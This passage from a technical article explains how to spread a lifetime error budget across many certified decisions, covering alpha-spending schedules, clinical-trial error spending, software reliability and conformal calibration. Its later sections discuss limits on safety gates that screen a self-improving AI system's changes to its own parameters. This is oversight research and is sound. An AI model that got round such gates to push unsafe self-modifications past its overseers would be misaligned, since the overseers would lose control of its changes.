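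The operator can also correct the forecast while some of the budget remains. Suppose that, after 500,000 decisions at a level of one in ten billion each, the operator learns that only 500,000 more will follow. The operator has spent 0.00005 and can divide the other 0.00095 equally among the remaining decisions, which gives each a level of 1.9 in a billion. If the deployment has no foreseeable end, no N is certain to be high enough, and the operator needs a schedule whose levels shrink as the decisions continue.

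## How does alpha-spending cover a lifetime with no known end?

When nobody knows how many decisions a deployment will need, the operator can still fix every error level in advance by letting the levels shrink. An alpha-spending schedule is a sequence of nonnegative shares γ_1, γ_2, γ_3, … that sum to at most 1. Decision k gets the error level α_k = γ_k B.

If a budget of 0.001 is split into shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the first certificate gets a level of 0.0005, the second 0.00025 and the third 0.000125. The levels never reach zero, but their total stays below 0.001 however many decisions follow.

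### Why the bound holds for an infinite sequence

By the union bound, the probability of at least one false certificate among the first n is at most α_1 + … + α_n, which is at most B for every n. As n grows, this probability converges to the probability that a false certificate ever occurs, so the lifetime error probability is also at most B, even if the deployment never ends.

*Online control of the familywise error rate* (Tian and Ramdas, 2020) proves the same result for statistical tests, again under any dependence between the errors. It shows that the expected number of errors is also at most B.

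The operator can end the deployment at any time, even in response to earlier results. Stopping adds no errors, so the bound still holds, although the rest of the budget goes unused.

The equal split is the schedule with γ_k = 1/N for the first N decisions and γ_k = 0 afterwards (Yao, Robertson and Jaki, 2026, *Online Control of the Family-wise Error Rate (FWER) for Multi-stage Platform Trials*). In the schedules below, the shares never reach zero.

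The Šidák level for independent errors becomes α_k = 1 − (1 − B)^(γ_k). The gain is as small here as with an equal split. Tian and Ramdas found it negligible even in simulations with a total of 0.2.

Each certificate needs its own number k. If a service runs on 100 servers and each counts from 1, the service spends every share 100 times. The operator can have all the servers use one counter, or give each server its own schedule with a budget of B/100.

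### Four schedules compared

The simplest schedule is geometric halving, γ_k = 2^(−k), in which each decision takes half of the remaining budget.

The shares γ_k = 1/(k(k+1)) fall more slowly. Each share equals 1/k − 1/(k+1), so the middle terms cancel in the sum and the first n shares add up to 1 − 1/(n+1). After n decisions, the unspent budget is B/(n+1).

The shares γ_k = 6/(π²k²) also fall with the square of k. They sum to 1 because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6. *Monitoring Discounted Sum Properties* (2026) uses this schedule, counting from zero, for a program that watches a running system and computes a confidence interval for each time step.

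A logarithmic schedule falls even more slowly. Its kth share is proportional to 1/((k+1) ln²(k+1)), where the added 1 avoids dividing by ln 1 = 0. These terms sum to about 2.11, so the operator divides each by 2.11 to make the shares sum to 1.

The table compares these shares with an equal split for a million decisions:

| Schedule | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 | k = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
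| 2^(−k) | 0.50 | 9.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.9 × 10⁻³¹ | 9.3 × 10⁻³⁰² | about 10⁻³⁰¹⁰³⁰ |
| 1/(k(k+1)) | 0.50 | 9.1 × 10⁻³ | 9.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻¹² |
| 6/(π²k²) | 0.61 | 6.1 × 10⁻³ | 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.1 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Logarithmic | 0.49 | 7.5 × 10⁻³ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 9.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Equal split, N = 1,000,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |

Geometric halving is practical only for a few decisions. It gives each of the first 19 decisions more than the equal split would, but by the hundredth decision the share is too small for any realistic certifier.

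Compared with an equal split over a million decisions, the schedule 1/(k(k+1)) gives decision k a larger share when k(k+1) is below one million. The first 999 decisions therefore get more and all later ones get less, since 1,000 × 1,001 is already 1,001,000. The first 1,000 decisions use 99.9 percent of the budget, leaving 0.1 percent for the other 999,000. With B = 0.001, the millionth certificate gets a level of 10⁻¹⁵, a million times smaller than under the equal split.

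The logarithmic schedule is better suited to long deployments. It gives each of roughly the first 6,200 decisions more than the equal split would, and it still has 6.9 percent of the budget left after 1,000. Its share for the millionth decision is about 2,500 times larger than that of 1/(k(k+1)), though still about 400 times smaller than the equal share. Early decisions lose little, because the logarithmic share is only slightly below 1/(k(k+1)) for the first 18 decisions and is above it from the 19th onwards.

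Intermediate schedules are also possible. Yao and colleagues mention shares proportional to k^(−1.6), which would give the millionth decision about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

How slowly the shares should fall depends on how long the deployment lasts. Tian and Ramdas analysed this for a stream of tests on normally distributed data, in which every test has the same chance of concerning a real effect and all real effects are equally strong. Among shares proportional to 1/k^q, the q that gives the most true findings on average over N tests falls towards 1 as N grows. They therefore recommend slowly falling shares, such as the logarithmic type, when the analyst knows nothing about the stream, but warn that shares that fall too slowly do worse if testing stops early, because the analyst has saved error budget for tests that never happen.

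### Why the levels must fall faster than 1/k

If the level for the kth decision is proportional to 1/k, the sum of the levels eventually exceeds any budget, as it does with a constant level, but it grows much more slowly. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows by at least 1/2 each time the number of decisions doubles. For example, 1/3 and 1/4 add up to more than 1/2, as do the four terms from 1/5 to 1/8 and the eight from 1/9 to 1/16.

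Shares proportional to 1/k can take a long time to exceed the budget, because the sum of 1/k is only about 14.4 after a million terms and 21.3 after a billion. An operator certain that the deployment will end by the millionth decision can therefore use shares of 1/(14.4k), which give the last decision a share of about 7 × 10⁻⁸. Extending the horizon to a billion decisions would reduce every share by only about a third. But no positive multiple of 1/k is small enough for an unlimited deployment.

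If a schedule's shares never increase, the first k shares are each at least γ_k. All the shares sum to at most 1, so kγ_k is at most 1 and γ_k is at most 1/k. The k-th decision therefore never gets more than it would from an equal split among k decisions. The schedule also cannot guarantee every decision a fixed fraction of that amount, because the shares would then be at least a constant multiple of 1/k and their sum would be infinite.

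The logarithmic schedule comes close to this limit. Shares proportional to 1/(k ln k) still have an infinite sum, but dividing them by another factor of ln k makes the sum finite. No schedule that works is the slowest, because for any schedule with a finite sum there is another whose shares fall more slowly and still have a finite sum.

### Steady monitoring of a single test

Bax, Sarkar and Shtoff (2024) obtained a related negative result in *Continuous Monitoring via Repeated Significance*, alternatively titled *Steady Continuous Monitoring is (Just Barely) Impossible for Tests of Unbounded Length*. Their setting differs from a stream of certificates.

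The paper concerns one A/B test, in which a company compares two versions of something, such as a web page. The company analyses the data repeatedly as they accumulate, with no limit on the number of analyses. An analysis is significant if its p-value is below a threshold. The test ends at the first analysis t when at least a fixed fraction u of the analyses so far have been significant.

This repetition makes the thresholds much less strict. With u = 0.1, a false result at the thousandth analysis or later requires at least 100 falsely significant analyses. In the worst case, these all occur together, so the thousandth analysis uses only a hundredth as much of the error budget as it otherwise would. In general, the threshold at analysis t can be u × t times its share of the budget, with u × t rounded up to a whole number.

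A constant threshold would therefore need shares that fall roughly as 1/t, and these have an infinite sum. Bax and colleagues conclude that no constant threshold can be used forever under this rule. However, shares proportional to 1/t^v have a finite sum for any v above 1. With v = 1.1, u = 0.1 and a total error of 0.05, the threshold only halves between the thousandth analysis and the millionth, from about 0.00024 to 0.00012.

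The error level is further from constant for certified decisions. One false certificate breaks the lifetime guarantee, so the operator cannot divide the error by a growing number of repetitions. With the same shares, a certificate's error level would fall by a factor of about 2,000 between the thousandth and the millionth decision.

### Blocks of doubling length

An operator can combine the equal split with an alpha-spending schedule by grouping the decisions into blocks. Block 1 contains decision 1, block 2 contains decisions 2 and 3, block 3 contains decisions 4 to 7, and so on, with each block twice as long as the last. The schedule assigns each block a share of the budget, and the decisions in the block split that share equally. The total is at most B if the block shares sum to at most 1.

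Suppose block j gets a share 1/(j(j+1)) of the error budget. The millionth decision falls in block 20, which has 524,288 decisions and a share of 1/420. Each decision in that block gets about 4.5 × 10⁻⁹ of the budget, compared with 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ under the logarithmic schedule. The two figures are similar because this method is a stepped version of the logarithmic schedule, with a block number that grows with the logarithm of the decision number k.

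Changing the share given to each block produces stepped versions of the other schedules. If block j gets the share 2^(−j), each decision's share falls roughly as 1/k², and the millionth decision gets about 1.8 × 10⁻¹². If every block got the same share, each decision's share would fall roughly as 1/k, and the budget would run out after finitely many blocks.

Bax and colleagues also use doubling blocks, but their thresholds are unsuitable for certificates. For a test that requires at least half of all analyses to be significant, they set thresholds of α/2, α/4, α/8 twice, α/16 four times and so on, where α is the total error allowed. The total error stays within α only because of that requirement. If the thresholds were used as plain error levels, the first four would add up to α, and the fifth would exceed the budget.

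### Using a rough forecast

The schedules above give very large shares of the budget to the first decisions, which suits an operator who has no idea whether the deployment will last for ten decisions or ten million. Usually the operator has some forecast and can spread the budget more evenly over the expected lifetime, keeping some in reserve.

One way is to use a geometric schedule that spends much less than half of the remaining budget on each decision. Bax and colleagues call this fraction the withdrawal rate. With a rate of one in a million, the shares start at 10⁻⁶ and fall to about 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ at the millionth decision. But they keep falling exponentially, so the method works badly if the number of decisions far exceeds the forecast.

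Bax and colleagues also suggest dropping the first terms of a slowly falling series and scaling up the rest. For 1/(k(k+1)), dropping all the terms before the m-th gives

γ_k = m / ((k + m − 1)(k + m)).

After n decisions, the unspent fraction of the budget is m/(n + m). If m is one million, half the budget is left after the first million decisions.

Blocks that double in length can serve the same purpose if the first block is as long as the forecast lifetime. If the first block holds a million decisions and the blocks get 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on of the error budget, each of the first million decisions gets half of what it would get if the whole budget were split equally among them.

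| Schedule built for about a million decisions | k = 1 | k = 1 million | k = 10 million | k = 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, withdrawal rate 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵⁰ |
| 1/(k(k+1)) without its first 999,999 terms | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 8.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 9.8 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Doubling blocks, first block of a million | 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
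| Equal split, N = 1,000,000 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 | 0 |

The doubling blocks are a good default for an operator with a reasonable forecast but no certain end. They halve the error level allowed for each use during the expected lifetime, and the guarantee still holds if the deployment lasts a hundred times longer than planned. How much the halving matters depends on how many extra noisy copies the smaller error level requires.

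### Error-spending functions in clinical trials

"Alpha-spending" has an older meaning in clinical trials, where statisticians divide an error budget among repeated looks at one hypothesis. Suppose a committee analyses a trial's accumulating results five times, each time testing the hypothesis that a drug has no effect compared with a placebo. At each look, the committee calculates a test statistic, which measures the difference between the groups in standard deviations. If the drug has no effect, the statistic at any single look has a 5 percent chance of being above 1.96 or below -1.96. If the committee used that threshold at all five looks, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 14 percent.

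An equal split would give each look a level of 0.01, which corresponds to a limit of 2.58. Two well-known sets of limits, the Pocock and O'Brien–Fleming boundaries, make better use of the same 5 percent. DeMets and Lan (1994), in *Interim Analysis*, give the constants for five equally spaced looks:

| Limit on the test statistic | Look 1 | Look 2 | Look 3 | Look 4 | Look 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
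| Equal split | 2.58 | 2.58 | 2.58 | 2.58 | 2.58 |
| Pocock | 2.41 | 2.41 | 2.41 | 2.41 | 2.41 |
| O'Brien–Fleming | 4.56 | 3.23 | 2.63 | 2.28 | 2.04 |

Pocock's limit of 2.41 gives each look a level of about 0.016. Over five looks these levels add up to 0.08, but the probability of any false alarm is only 0.05, because each look includes all the data from earlier looks and so false alarms tend to occur together. The correlation between two looks is the square root of the ratio of the smaller amount of data to the larger, which for looks 4 and 5 is √(4/5), or about 0.89. Statisticians know these correlations before the trial starts, so they can calculate the probability of at least one false alarm, while the union bound gives only an upper limit.

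The O'Brien–Fleming boundary makes it very hard to stop a trial early, when few patients have results. This allows a final limit of 2.04, close to the 1.96 used in a trial with a single analysis.

In their original form, both boundaries require the committee to fix the number of looks in advance. This caused problems in the Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial, which compared propranolol with a placebo in 3,837 patients. Its monitoring board planned seven looks with an O'Brien–Fleming boundary and stopped the trial after the sixth, almost a year early, when the statistic reached 2.82 against a limit of 2.23. Critics later noted that the board had met at calendar intervals, although the method assumes equal numbers of deaths between looks. It was also unclear what limits would have applied if the board had added a meeting.

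Lan and DeMets solved this problem in *Discrete sequential boundaries for clinical trials* (1983) with an error-spending function α*(t). Here t is the fraction of the planned data collected so far, and the function rises from 0 at the start to the total error α at t = 1. At each look, the statistician sets a new limit so that the probability of crossing it now, without having crossed an earlier one, equals the increase in α*(t) since the previous look. This calculation uses only past and present looks, so the committee need not decide how many will follow.

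The choice of function determines when the trial spends its error. Lan and DeMets approximated Pocock's boundary with

α*(t) = α ln(1 + (e − 1)t),

which spends 62 percent of the total by the halfway point. For the O'Brien–Fleming boundary, they used

α*(t) = 2 − 2Φ(z/√t), with z = Φ⁻¹(1 − α/2).

In a one-sided test with α = 0.05, this function spends less than 0.006 by the halfway point.

Separate queries to a classifier offer no comparable gain, because two images from different users do not share a known proportion of their data. The operator therefore has no correlation to use in the calculation. The independence that comes from fresh noise gives only the small Šidák gain. An error-spending function also requires the trial to have a planned end, because t is a fraction of the planned total amount of data, although the number of looks can stay open.

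Error-spending functions could still be useful within a single certificate. A certifier might check its count after 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 noisy copies and stop as soon as the evidence is sufficient. All three checks concern the same claim about the same image, so an error-spending function could divide α_k among them. The certifier would have to calculate the boundaries from the binomial distribution, because the published ones rely on a normal approximation that is unreliable at levels such as one in a billion.

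Yao and colleagues combine the two methods for platform trials, in which new treatments can join at any time. An online procedure gives each treatment an error level, and clinical-trial boundaries divide that level among the looks at its data.

### How the name came to cover separate hypotheses

*α‐investing* (Foster and Stine, 2008) compared its method for testing many hypotheses in sequence with the alpha-spending of sequential trials. *Asymptotic Online FWER Control for Dependent Test Statistics* (Jankovic, Fischer and Brannath, 2025) credits Foster and Stine with introducing the online setting, in which an unknown number of hypotheses arrive one at a time, and with the alpha-spending algorithm for that setting. It describes the algorithm as an online version of the weighted Bonferroni correction.

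Foster and Stine mainly wanted to limit the proportion of false findings. They mentioned only in passing, according to Tian and Ramdas, that an online Bonferroni method they called alpha-spending would control the familywise error rate, which is a stricter guarantee. Tian and Ramdas studied that guarantee in detail and used alpha-spending, with shares γ_k that sum to 1, as the baseline for their own methods. One of their examples is a project to describe 20,000 strains of genetically modified mice, in which researchers keep testing new hypotheses as data on more strains arrive. They distinguish this from testing one hypothesis repeatedly as its data grow.

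Some papers still mix the two meanings. Bax and colleagues, for instance, write about α-spending across looks at one test but divide the budget with the union bound, which ignores the correlations between looks. Confusing the meanings can invalidate a guarantee. If an operator applied Pocock's level of 0.016 to five separate certificates with independent errors, the probability of at least one false certificate could be nearly 8 percent instead of the intended 5 percent.

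## What does a smaller error level cost, and when can it not be bought?

Dividing a lifetime error budget among many decisions can push the error level of a single certificate down to one in a billion or less. How hard that level is to reach depends on where the evidence for each certificate comes from. A smoothing certifier can reach it by drawing a modest number of extra noisy copies of the image. An operator who relies on one fixed test set gets no new evidence for each decision, so the budget soon runs out.

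### The price in noisy copies

Suppose an operator wants to certify that the top class has a share of at least 0.99, which gives a radius of 2.33σ. In the most favourable case, all n noisy copies fall in the guessed class. If the true share were 0.99 or lower, this would happen with probability at most 0.99ⁿ. The lower bound at level α is then α^(1/n), as Cohen and colleagues note, and it reaches 0.99 when

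n ≥ ln(1/α) / ln(1/0.99).

The number of copies needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/α, because each extra copy multiplies the chance of a false certificate by 0.99. Making α ten times smaller takes about 229 more copies.

The table gives the number of copies needed with a lifetime budget of 0.001. The first row uses the usual error level for a single certificate, which gives no lifetime guarantee.

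| Rule for the level | 1st decision | 1,000th | 1,000,000th | Average over a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed level of 0.001 | 688 | 688 | 688 | 688 |
| Equal split, N = 1,000,000 | 2,062 | 2,062 | 2,062 | 2,062 |
| Doubling blocks, first block of a million | 2,131 | 2,131 | 2,131 | 2,131 |
| Logarithmic | 758 | 1,834 | 2,659 | about 2,540 |
| 1/(k(k+1)) | 757 | 2,063 | 3,437 | about 3,240 |
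| Halving, 2^(−k) | 757 | 69,655 | about 69 million | about 34 million |

A guarantee that covers a million decisions therefore takes three times as many copies of each image as a guarantee that covers one. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to run 100,000 copies of an ImageNet image. At that rate, the equal split takes 2.3 seconds per image and the fixed level takes 0.8 seconds.

The schedules without a fixed horizon are also practical, except for halving. An operator with no forecast can use the logarithmic schedule, which needs about 23 percent more copies per image than the equal split. One with a good forecast can use doubling blocks, which need 69 extra copies per image, or 3 percent.

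Real images rarely produce complete agreement. If the true share is 0.995, about one copy in 200 falls in another class. The certifier then needs roughly 4,500 copies at an error level of 0.001 and 13,400 at one in a billion, again about three times as many. These figures come from the Chernoff bound, a standard estimate for binomial counts. Images with shares just above 0.99 need far more copies at any level.

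### Why the equal split needs the least sampling

When the operator knows N and every decision has the same target, no other division of the budget needs fewer copies in total. Write the cost of decision k as c ln(1/α_k), where c is about 99.5 for a target share of 0.99. The operator wants to minimise the sum of these costs while keeping α_1 + … + α_N = B. The method of Lagrange multipliers adds the constraint to the cost with an unknown weight λ:

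c ln(1/α_1) + … + c ln(1/α_N) + λ(α_1 + … + α_N − B).

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each α_k is zero, so −c/α_k + λ = 0 and α_k = c/λ. The levels are therefore all equal, and since they must add up to B, each is B/N. This solution is a minimum because ln(1/α) is convex.

Suppose two decisions have the same error level, and the operator moves half of one decision's level to the other. The first decision then needs 69 more copies. The second, now at one and a half times its old level, needs only 40 fewer, so the total rises by 29.

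If the number of copies needed to reach a given level varies between decisions in proportion to c_k, the same calculation gives α_k = c_k/λ, so decisions that need more copies should get proportionally larger levels. Suppose half of a million images need a share of 0.99 and the other half need 0.999, which takes ten times as many copies. The best division gives the second half levels ten times as high, but it uses only 1.9 percent fewer copies in total than an equal split. An equal split is therefore a reasonable choice even when some decisions need more copies than others.

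### The price in radius

An operator can also keep the number of copies fixed and accept a smaller radius. With 100,000 copies, the radius is largest when they all agree, and it then equals σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/100,000)). This is 3.81σ at a level of 0.001, 3.53σ at one in a billion, and 3.39σ at the level that the 1/(k(k+1)) schedule assigns to the millionth decision. If 99,000 of the copies agree and σ = 0.5, the radius falls from 1.145 at a level of 0.001 to about 1.13 at one in a billion. Cohen and colleagues varied α on ImageNet and also found that certified accuracy was not very sensitive to it.

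Raising the radius takes many more copies than lowering the error level. Tripling the copies to 300,000 restores the cap of 3.81σ at an error level of one in a billion. Raising the cap to 5σ takes about 24 million copies even at a level of 0.001, because agreement among all the copies must then be enough to establish a share above 0.9999997.

The error level is a serious obstacle only under the halving schedule. With 100,000 copies, this schedule limits the certified radius to 2.46σ at the thousandth decision. After the 99,990th decision, the lower bound is below one half even when all the copies agree, so the certifier abstains on every image.

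### One test set for the whole lifetime

The logarithmic scaling depends on fresh evidence for every decision. Suppose the certificate claims that the label is correct, and the only evidence is a test of the finished classifier on labelled examples. The operator cannot repeat this test for each query because nobody knows the correct label of a new image.

If the classifier makes no errors in n tests, the upper bound on its error rate ε, at calibration failure probability δ, is 1 − δ^(1/n), or about ln(1/δ)/n. With 10,000 error-free tests and δ = 0.01, ε is at most 0.00046. The operator's promise can fail because the test gave a false bound, or because the classifier makes an error even though the bound is true. By the union bound, the probability of either over N decisions is at most δ + Nε.

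With a lifetime error budget of 5 percent, 1 percentage point goes to δ and 4 remain for errors. Dividing 0.04 by the per-decision error bound of 0.00046 gives about 86.9, so the guarantee covers 86 decisions. It would cover 87 instead of 86 with the best choice of δ, or 88 with the original δ if errors are assumed to be independent. A guarantee for a million decisions would need about 115 million error-free tests.

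The operator therefore needs about 115 error-free tests for every decision covered. For a million decisions, that is 115 million images, which one person would need about 18 years to label, working without a break at five seconds an image. Checking the million decisions by hand would be far less work.

The sum δ + Nε is a cautious calculation, and a weaker promise covers more decisions. Suppose the operator deploys the classifier only if it passes all 10,000 tests, and promises in advance that the chance of its passing and then making an error is at most 5 percent. For a classifier with error rate ε, this chance is (1 − ε)ⁿ(1 − (1 − ε)^N). It is small when ε is high, because the classifier rarely passes, and when ε is very low, because it rarely errs afterwards. The chance is largest for ε near 0.00009, where it stays within 5 percent for about 1,450 decisions. But a classifier with that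 error rate that has passed the test would then have a 13 percent chance of an error, so the promise gives less assurance to someone relying on the deployed system. Even this weaker promise requires nearly seven error-free tests for each decision.

No alpha-spending schedule can improve on this. A schedule only sets how small each error probability must be, and the certifier still needs evidence that meets each level. The fixed classifier has the same error rate on every query, whatever level the operator assigns, and the test cannot show that this rate is below 0.00046. Shares of 1/(k(k+1)) would require a smaller rate from the ninth decision onwards, so this schedule would support only eight certificates instead of 86.

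Declining to answer on difficult images may lower the error rate among the remaining answers. The operator still has to demonstrate the lower rate with labelled examples, and even zero errors on all 10,000 gives the same upper bound of 0.00046.

### Calibration size in conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction has a similar limit. This method returns a set of labels instead of a single one, with a guarantee that the set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α. It works in three steps:

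1. The operator takes n labelled calibration examples and computes a score for each, which is higher when the classifier considers the true label less plausible.
2. The operator sorts the scores and takes the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.
3. For a new input, the set contains every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

The guarantee holds because the score of a new example from the same population is equally likely to take any position among the n + 1 scores. When α is below 1/(n + 1), the threshold would have to be the calibration score in position n + 1, but there are only n. The method then has no finite threshold and must return every label, which always includes the true one but rules none out.

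An equal split sets α = B/N, so the operator needs at least N/B − 1 calibration examples. For a million decisions, that is about 20 million examples with a budget of 0.05 and about a billion with a budget of 0.001.

With 10,000 calibration examples and a budget of 0.05, the union bound allows 500 decisions, and an exact calculation allows only 526. With this many decisions, the threshold is the highest calibration score, so some set misses its true label only if the highest score among the n calibration examples and N new examples belongs to a new one. The probability of this is N/(n + N), which must be at most 0.05. The sets may also be large, because the single worst-classified calibration example determines the threshold for all of them.

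### The argument about flight software

Engineers met the same problem decades ago with software for aircraft and nuclear plants. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a requirement that a system fail with probability at most 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour mission. If the software handles ten inputs a second, the mission contains 360,000 inputs, and the probability of failure on each must be about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. A system at the limit would run an average of 10¹⁰ hours, or more than a million years, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies in parallel would reduce the wait to 114 years.

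The requirement is less extreme than it may sound when applied to a whole fleet. At a rate of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, the probability that 1,000 aircraft suffer at least one such failure over 30 years is about 0.1, according to Littlewood and Strigini (1993) in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*.

Butler and Finelli also asked whether the trend in failure probability during debugging could replace some of the testing. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after engineers removed the first bug to less than 0.001 after they removed the sixth. If this trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

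Progress slows because frequent faults tend to show up first, leaving the rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. They add that a repair can introduce a new fault, so the earlier record may not apply to the new version.

Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, a system that receives one input a day but that engineers can test in a tenth of a second per input. Such a system would need 1.3 years of testing under the same requirement. Many classifiers resemble this case, since an operator can run test images quickly and on many machines. However, they point out that the tester has to determine whether each answer is correct. For an image classifier, that usually means obtaining a label.

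Nearly two decades after their first paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, judged its basic message still valid. Cheaper computers had made much longer tests possible, but the main doubt had moved to whether the test equipment and the method of judging the answers could be trusted. They also rejected the common reading that they had set a universal numerical limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. What anyone can establish depends on the system, the claim and the available evidence. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, similarly holds that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case but unlikely to be practical in every case.

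### Gates with a fixed trade-off

*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) considers a related problem, in which an AI system repeatedly proposes changes to its own parameters and a gate accepts or rejects each one. The gate's true acceptance rate (TPR) is the probability that it accepts a safe change, and its false acceptance rate is the probability that it accepts an unsafe one. Scrivens writes the false acceptance rate as δ, but we write it as α here because it serves as an error level.

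A gate can always lower α by rejecting more changes, but it then rejects more safe ones too. Scrivens derives a limit on this trade-off:

TPR ≤ C α^β, with β below 1.

The proof compares how safe and unsafe changes look to the gate. Let P⁺ be the distribution of the gate's measurements for safe changes and P⁻ the distribution for unsafe ones. Let L be the likelihood ratio, which states how many times more probable a measurement is under P⁺ than under P⁻. If the gate accepts whenever the measurement falls in a region A, then α = P⁻(A), and TPR is the integral of L over A with respect to P⁻. Hölder's inequality bounds this integral by a product of two factors for any q above 1:

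TPR ≤ (∫ L^q dP⁻)^(1/q) × P⁻(A)^(1 − 1/q).

The first factor, C, depends on how different the two distributions are, not on the gate. The second is α^β, with β = 1 − 1/q. For q = 2 this is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

Suppose the levels fall at least as fast as 1/k^p for some p above 1, as they do under 1/(k(k+1)). The limits on TPR then fall at least as fast as 1/k^(pβ). If q is large enough, pβ exceeds 1, and if C is finite for that q, the limits have a finite sum. The gate will therefore accept only a finite number of safe changes on average, however long the system runs.

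Suppose each measurement is a single normally distributed number, and the means for safe and unsafe changes are one standard deviation apart, which Scrivens calls a separation of 1. If every proposed change is safe, then with a budget of 0.001 and shares of 1/(k(k+1)), even the best gate would accept only about 0.03 changes on average over an unlimited lifetime, so it would probably never accept anything.

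The argument fails for schedules that decrease more slowly, such as 1/(k ln²k). Raising these levels to a power β below 1 makes their sum infinite, so the bound no longer limits the total. Scrivens acknowledges that in principle the best gate can then accept an unlimited number of safe changes within a finite error budget. This happens with two normal distributions, because at small α the best gate's TPR is roughly α multiplied by a factor that grows faster than any power of ln(1/α), which outweighs the ln²k in the schedule.

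### The ceiling for a known horizon

Scrivens gives a second limit that covers every schedule. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best gate at a given α accepts the changes with the highest likelihood ratios. Its TPR is a concave function of α, so equal levels give the largest total, and the expected number of safe changes accepted in N decisions is at most

N × TPR(B/N).

The equal split is therefore the best choice here too, although it optimises the number of acceptances rather than the sampling cost.

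For normal distributions with separation Δ, TPR(α) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + Δ). With Δ = 1, B = 1 and N = 1,000,000 decisions, the gate accepts at most 87 safe changes. Increasing N from 10,000 to 1,000,000 raises this maximum only from about 33 to 87.

A total of B = 1 guarantees nothing over the gate's lifetime, so any meaningful guarantee would have a ceiling below 87. With B = 0.001, the ceiling is 0.29, and the gate would most likely reject all million safe changes.

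### What changes when evidence can grow

The ceiling assumes that the gate gets the same kind of measurement each time, however small the level becomes. A smoothing certifier avoids this restriction by drawing more noisy copies. A gate could do the same if it could take several independent measurements of each change. With normal distributions, averaging n measurements multiplies the separation by √n. The ceilings for a million decisions then become:

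| Independent measurements per change | Combined separation | Ceiling with B = 1 | Ceiling with B = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 87 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 2 | 2,950 | 32 |
| 16 | 4 | 226,000 | 22,900 |
| 36 | 6 | 894,000 | 501,000 |

With 36 measurements per change, the gate could accept half of all safe changes while keeping the lifetime error probability to at most 0.001. Under a schedule without a fixed horizon, the number of measurements per change would have to keep growing, but only slowly. At an error level of 10⁻¹⁵, the gate needs 64 measurements to accept half of the safe changes.

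This does not contradict Scrivens's theorem. An extension of the theorem to changing distributions requires a fixed limit on the Rényi divergence between P⁺ and P⁻, which measures how much they differ. Taking n independent measurements multiplies this divergence by n, so it exceeds any fixed limit once there are enough measurements. Scrivens argues that a gate cannot avoid the trade-off by learning from experience, because learning only selects a different point on the same curve. That holds if experience improves the decision rule but adds no information about each change.

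In practice, reaching a smaller error level depends on whether more independent evidence is available and how much effort it takes to gather. Repeating a deterministic test on the same change adds no evidence. Running the changed system in new situations can add some, but each run takes time and someone has to judge the result.

### A gate with no false acceptances

Scrivens proposes to avoid the trade-off with a verifier that never accepts an unsafe change. It starts from parameters θ₀ that the operator has already checked on a fixed list of situations. Let m be the safety margin, for example the smallest distance between a robot and any obstacle in those situations. Let L now be a Lipschitz constant, so changing the parameters by a distance d moves the robot's path by at most Ld. The verifier accepts any parameters less than m/L from θ₀, because the path then moves by less than m and cannot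 reach an obstacle.

If L is correct, the verifier uses none of the error budget, like other deterministic methods. It guarantees safety only in the listed situations, and it rejects every change outside the ball of radius m/L, including safe ones.

The verifier also shows how much the theorem depends on its overlap assumption, which requires every region that contains safe changes with positive probability to contain unsafe ones too. The ball contains only safe changes, so the assumption fails for any gate that sees the parameters in full. Like a classifier, the verifier accepts one region and rejects the rest. Its advantage comes from a proof that the region it accepts contains no unsafe changes, while the theorem applies to gates whose measurements mix safe and unsafe changes everywhere.

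The ball's radius then depends on L. For small controllers, Scrivens calculates a proven upper bound on L, but the resulting ball is often tiny. For a controller with 17,408 parameters, the bound is about 770 times the experimental estimate, which makes the radius smaller by the same factor.

Scrivens estimated L for GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, by varying 147,456 added parameters in 100 random directions, measuring how quickly the model's prediction quality changed, and multiplying the result by five. Random directions can easily miss the worst one in a space that large, so the estimate is not a proven upper bound. All 50 changes that Scrivens then sampled inside the ball were safe. By the formula for error-free tests, 50 successes exclude only failure rates above 5.8 percent at 95 percent confidence, so they do not prove that the rate is zero.

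In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini distinguished between evidence that software is free of faults and evidence that its failure rate is below a particular positive number. Proofs and careful development give an operator some degree of confidence in the first claim. An estimated L likewise gives the operator an uncertain claim of zero error, and the lifetime calculation must account for that uncertainty separately.

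### The companion experiments

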